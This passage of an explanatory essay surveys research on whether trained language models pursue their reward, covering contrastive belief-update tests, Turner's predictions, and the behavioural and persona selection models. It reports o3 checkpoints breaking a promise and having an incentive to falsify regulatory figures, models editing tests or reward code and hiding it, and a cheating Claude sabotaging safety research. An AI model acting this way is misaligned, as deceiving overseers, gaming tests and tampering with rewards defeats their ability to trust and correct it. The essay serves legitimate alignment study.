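The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time is a simple example. A list of 1,000 of its left or right turns takes 1,000 bits, one per turn. A reader who knows where the cheese was each time and how often the mouse goes towards it needs only about 722 bits. Anyone can check this saving, including people who dislike talk of goals, and it holds even though the mouse turns the wrong way about 200 times. Dennett also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour without either being wrong, much as McGregor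 and colleagues allow several interpretations.

Dennett's idea of real patterns is a good answer to anyone who thinks goals exist only in the observer's imagination. It helps less with prediction, because a pattern that compresses past behaviour may not continue. On the CoinRun training levels, "wants the coin" and "wants to go right" both described the program's behaviour well, and both patterns were real in Dennett's sense. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a more worrying case, in which a model behaves helpfully because helping serves some other objective. Its helpfulness would also be a real pattern, but would last only as long as it served that objective.

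Some critics think no amount of behaviour could show that a system is an agent. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) compares a witness with a courtroom recording that contains the same true statement. Only the witness has a duty to tell the truth, so very different things can produce identical outputs. That point is convincing, but Sarma also argues that language models trained on human feedback can't be agents, because maximising an objective determines everything they do. This confuses the training process with the trained model, which may or may not maximise anything when it runs.

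Looking inside the network could help when its behaviour is consistent with several goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might be able to tell which outcomes it is directed towards, in a way that holds up in new situations. In 2024 they considered such methods to be at an early stage. For the CoinRun program, this would mean finding the parts of the network that respond to the coin and to the wall, then altering each to see whether the character heads somewhere else.

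## Testing whether trained language models pursue their reward

Suppose a company trains a coding model on 10,000 tasks, and its automated grader gives high scores to exactly the programs that the developers want. A model that aims to write what the developers want could get a perfect score, and so could a model that aims to write what the grader will reward. The company can't determine from the answers which model it has. As with the robot that moved east, no amount of evidence that both descriptions predict equally well changes the odds between them.

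In CoinRun, moving the coins in a few training levels taught the network to pay more attention to them. That remedy isn't available here because no training task can reward a model for going against its grader; the reward is whatever the grader gives. When the grader makes a mistake, a model that follows the grader scores higher, which is why Christiano expects training to favour such models. Researchers therefore have to create, outside training, a conflict between the grader and the developers that the model believes is real.

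### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They measure this by changing those beliefs and seeing how much the behaviour changes. The boat program that circled the lagoon wasn't reward-seeking in this sense, because it could learn to collect points without representing whatever awarded them.

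Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is the obvious way to change a model's beliefs about it, but capable models often suspect a trick. When given a prompt in which the grader and the user preferred different coding styles, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and used the user's style. Another model also chose the user's style, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. OpenAI concludes that such experiments can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

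Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models a little further on thousands of invented news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents describing what various parties wanted from code. In one, a transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's leadership insisted on double quotation marks. The researchers chose preferences like this because a model has no reason of its own to follow them. They also left out descriptions of how AI models behave, since a model might copy the behaviour.

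Their first experiments, which changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time, failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and started using comprehensions. A model whose goal is to please users could similarly infer what users like from what the grader likes.

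The solution was to give two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Let $p$ be the share of programs that use a given style when the model believes that the grader wants it and the other party wants the alternative, and let $q$ be the share when the model believes the reverse. The measure is the gap between the two copies:

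$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps the measure informative when a style is already very common. A rise from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point, but it roughly doubles the odds.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing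 the result.

### A promise not to use a tool

Højmark and colleagues tested honesty with a programming task that a model can finish only by using a restricted editing tool. To get the access rights the tool requires, the model must first promise a supervisor never to use the tool. They gave this task to an early and a late *checkpoint* of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

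| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two beliefs multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail unless it finished the job, so it made the promise and broke it. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one on a second task, in which a model has an incentive to falsify figures in a report to regulators.

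The coding styles showed a similar trend. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average across these sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, which suggests that the growth wasn't just due to later checkpoints absorbing documents better. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on the task with the promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets, including a realistic one where the model solves exercises in several steps.

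A further experiment used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. Swapping the beliefs about the grader changed the use of comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, the change rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models became more responsive to a grader's preference about comprehensions.

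Other companies' models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model represents environments where cheating is easy differently from those where it is hard, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is good evidence that the representation affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model would resolve a conflict between the grader and its developers.

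### What the gap leaves open

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it was given any of the documents, so the 87% does not show the effect of telling a model that lying is rewarded. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below where it had started, probably because they all discussed honesty and made it more salient. The difference between two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

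These checkpoints come from a single run of one model family, which OpenAI devoted to capabilities, without safety training. None of them is the o3 that the public used. The tasks were mostly short and simple. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so someone who tries it on a new model and finds no gap won't know whether the model is indifferent to its grader or the recipe needs more work.

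The method also depends on models believing what they learn from the documents. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* asked whether the method works only because no company yet uses such tests in training, and models therefore haven't learned to distrust documents. The researchers share the worry that more capable models might notice the change in their beliefs and hide their real preferences, but they found no clear signs of doubt in the models they tested.

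Even a perfect measurement of this kind couldn't show why a model follows its grader. A model may seek approval as an end in itself, or to avoid being changed so that it can pursue something else later. In both cases, its behaviour would change in the same way when the grader's preferences appeared to change. The definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

### What Turner now predicts

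After language models began cheating on tests, people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 argument that trained policies usually won't seek reward. He thinks it doesn't, and attributes the confusion to the term "reward hacking", which researchers have used since 2016 for two things. One is specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. The other is trying to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner's argument was about seeking reward for its own sake, and he says nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming.

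He does withdraw his argument that a system wouldn't yet be thinking about reward early in training. The argument fits a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has learned from text about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, partly because a model that has learned from text that clever AIs chase reward may do the same once it takes itself to be a clever AI.

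Turner doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It might want reward as a means to something else. The sentence counts against his view only if the model wants reward as an end.

As evidence for his view, Turner cites an experiment that Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery about politics and leading up to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, a situation it hadn't trained on. Turner says the model changed the code in 8 of 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues reported 45 of 32,768, including 7 in which it also altered tests to hide the change. The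 rate is still only about 1 in 700, so Turner's conclusion that the model rarely tampered is right. But a model that hadn't trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 trials, so learning to game the easier tasks had some effect.

Turner also made two predictions that could turn out to be false. The first is that nobody will find a system that standard reinforcement learning has turned into a reward optimiser. To prove him wrong, the system would have to meet three conditions:

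1. Given a clear choice, it picks reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
2. It learned this from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximise reward.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward, instead of just finding an unintended way to complete the task.

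The second prediction is about where the behaviour comes from. Someone would have to show, for instance, that the behaviour also appears in a model that was never trained on text about AI.

The contrastive study doesn't meet these conditions. A model that breaks its promise to finish a job gets the reward by completing the task, so this result can't show whether it would give up the reward or the task. In the quotation-mark test, the model completes the task whichever style it uses. A third test comes closer, because the user asks for an odd number while a note attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. In one published transcript, a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number, which earns the reward without completing the task. But it didn't interfere with the grader, and one selected transcript doesn't show how often models respond this way. Across the study's tests that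 stated grader preferences in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

The study bears on Turner's broader expectation that systems won't care *primarily* about reward. In the conflicts it set up, the late checkpoint often put the grader ahead of its developers and users. The study supports his decision to withdraw the argument about early training, since the models clearly had a usable idea of a grader and relied on it more as training went on. He also argues that reward isn't a policy's goal merely by definition, and that the reward functions people use don't describe what those people want. Both claims would still be true if a laboratory trained a reward optimiser.

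*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) tests the choice between score and task more directly, using agents that can see a running score, such as an account balance or a performance dashboard, while they work. Che and Wu report that reinforcement learning can make a policy pursue the displayed score at the expense of its real task, even in kinds of work it wasn't trained on. But the displayed score is an input, as it was for Branwen's network with a memory, and pursuing it is different from tampering with the process that computes the training reward. The result therefore seems to bear more on Turner's first condition than on his third.

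### Several motives for the same behaviour

Suppose that we knew a model was doing whatever earned reward in training. We would still have to guess what it would do elsewhere. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the *behavioural selection model* for this purpose. It treats training as a process that selects among motives, and asks which motives lead to actions that help those same motives survive. The consequences of an action in training form a chain:

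$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{reward} \rightarrow \text{selection} \rightarrow \text{influence in use} \rightarrow \text{long-term power}$$

A model that wants any of the later links has a reason to earn reward, because reward leads to all of them. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, gives that name to models that want reward or something close to it on the chain, such as being selected or having influence once the company deploys them. *Schemers* want long-term power and seek selection only as a means to it. A model could also earn as much reward with a *kludge*, a collection of narrower motives, such as passing visible tests and pleasing the user, that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour.

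All three can do equally well in training, so training performance alone can't determine which one develops. A fitness-seeker has a single goal that applies to every task, so training may strengthen it throughout. A schemer has this advantage too, but it also needs to keep checking whether earning reward still serves its long-term plan. During training, earning reward always serves that plan. Mallen suggests that reasoning which never changes the outcome may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. The argument is plausible but speculative, because nobody has measured how much of a network's resources such reasoning uses.

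Models that want reward can also differ in which reward they want. One may care about the whole *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward, while another cares only about the rewards that training counts towards its current action. These two models behave identically when a company gives a single reward at the end, as is usual for language models. They would behave differently in Farquhar and colleagues' myopic training, where the reward for a program doesn't count towards the tests the model wrote earlier. A model that cared about the whole episode would still gain by writing easy tests for its later program to pass, while one that cared only about the current action would not.

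Training doesn't always select what earns the most reward, either. Many algorithms limit how far a single update can change the policy. Suppose this limit makes any reward above 1 count as only 1 in the update. A safe action that always earns 1 still averages 1. A gamble with a 10% chance of earning 20, and otherwise nothing, has an average reward of 2 but counts for only 0.1 on average. In this simplified case, a model that aimed to be selected would take the safe action, and training would favour it over a model that aimed for the most reward.

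Mallen proposes an *honest test* to tell some of these motives apart. Developers offer a model real control over its own reward on an isolated computer, and truthfully tell it that they might not deploy it if it misuses this control. The next table compares this test with the contrastive test for idealised versions of each motive.

| What the model wants | When it learns that the grader's preferences have changed | In an honest test |
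|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | follows the grader | sets its reward to the maximum |
| Influence in use | follows the grader | behaves well |
| Long-term power | follows the grader | behaves well |
| A kludge of narrower aims | changes little | depends on the aims |

The contrastive results therefore count against a kludge that doesn't involve the grader, but don't favour any of the first three rows over the other two. According to the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who saw o3's reasoning from the end of its capabilities training often called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found it less worrying for that reason, but the promise experiment can't confirm that description.

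An honest test works only if the model trusts the offer, and it has good reason for doubt because developers who saw it seize its reward could interrupt and retrain it. If they then trained against failures on the test, they might teach the model to disbelieve such offers, or end up with one that wants influence and hides it. Redwood Research is most concerned about a company that repeatedly notices a problem, trains until the signs disappear, and deploys the result because its competitors won't wait.

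The same possibility limits a simpler safeguard, preventing a model's grades of its own work from affecting its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports that this removes the immediate incentive for a model to inflate its grades, at least for models of current size. But it warns that a model aware of its situation might still inflate them to influence whether developers deploy it. A model that cared only about reward on the current episode would have no reason to do that.

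Mallen acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out a great deal. In particular, it does little to explain how a model's motives might change when the model reflects on them or shares ideas with other copies of itself. He thinks these processes could matter more than selection, much as culture explains many human motives that evolution doesn't.

### A character learned from text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest a different way to personify a language model. To predict what people in a story will say, a base model has to represent what they believe and want. The paper calls the characters that the model learns to simulate *personas*. Later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this view, it is the Assistant that has beliefs and goals, much as Hamlet has goals although the play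 doesn't. So "the AI" in "the AI wants reward" could also mean the Assistant.

The persona selection model's main prediction is that when training rewards an answer, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of person who would give it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account, applies this to a version of Claude that learned to cheat on programming tasks. This version also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, although cheating at programming gives no practical reason for either. On this account, the Assistant became more malicious in general because people who cheat are more likely than others to be malicious.

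Explicitly asking the model to cheat during training prevented this wider change. An account that considered only which actions earned reward wouldn't predict the difference, because the model was rewarded for cheating in both cases. The persona selection model predicts it, since someone who cheats on request is just following instructions. The behavioural selection model can also accommodate the result. When the prompt asks for cheating, a model that aims only to follow instructions can score as well as one that pursues reward, so training is less likely to replace it.

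Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. The views they describe range from the network only simulating characters, with no aims of its own, to the network having alien aims and playing the Assistant only while that suits it. In an intermediate case, a network that a company trains to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters wants to keep the user engaged. A network could pursue reward in the same way. Interviewing the Assistant about its goals wouldn't reveal this, but a contrastive test might still show that the behaviour depends on the grader.

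One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless question about dice if it lands heads, or for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. When the model was made to continue the *user's* message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of this experiment, the version of the model from before the later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A model that only predicts text should not favour either outcome, so the later training did more than improve its predictions. However, Marks and colleagues point out that each of the views above can explain the result.

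This flexibility is a weakness because it makes the theory hard to refute. When a model makes a mistake that no person would make, such as getting 3 + 5 = 8 both right and wrong in one answer, the theory's proponents suggest that it is trying to simulate a sensible character and failing. That may well be true. Similarly, one could explain the late o3 checkpoint by saying that months of graded exercises turned the Assistant into the kind of student who studies only what will be on the exam. But the theory didn't predict this, whereas the argument from selection led people to expect that more reinforcement learning would make models attend more to their graders.

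### Telling the two accounts apart

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, made part of the persona idea measurable. Companies often train a model with a fixed instruction at the top of every conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of a playful character. Sometimes the model shows what it learned only under that instruction, and sometimes the behaviour spreads to conversations without it. Zhao and colleagues proposed that a default persona influences all the others, so behaviour should spread further when the training instruction puts the model in a state close to its default.

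They trained 120 versions of two small models, using 15 instructions and four behaviours, including cheating on programming tests and mentioning goblins. Before each training run, they measured how far the instruction moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. The further it moved, the more the new behaviour stayed tied to the instruction, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

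They also changed the distance from the default persona directly. Normally, a model that learned to cheat under the playful instruction cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under that instruction than under others. When they first trained the model to answer the playful instruction in its default manner, the difference disappeared. This makes it more likely that closeness to the default persona causes behaviour to spread, rather than just correlating with the cause.

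In a reinforcement-learning experiment, cheating rose to 42–55% of answers under every instruction tested. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference persona cut cheating to at most 0.2%, and the model still became more accurate. The penalty is useful whichever theory is right, but its effect doesn't show whether the cheating model was pursuing reward. The 120 versions in the main comparison can't show this either, because they learned by imitating examples and received no reward.

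Combining the two methods could bring us closer to an answer. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that adding stories about well-behaved AIs to a model's early training text makes the later assistant behave better. If reward-seeking comes mainly from the character, then adding stories about AIs that keep their word regardless of what the grader rewards should shrink the gap in the promise experiment, even after the same reinforcement learning. If it comes mainly from selection, the gap should grow back as training continues, because following the grader still gets more reward.

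The balance between the two may also shift over time. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed the persona model becoming less accurate during 2025, when companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they think it could. A commenter on *The persona selection model* asked what will happen once companies spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on predicting text. One way to find out is the experiment in Turner's second prediction, which removes everything about AI from the training text. If a model still learned to pursue its reward, it couldn't have learned this from stories about machines that do, although it might have learned it from stories about people.
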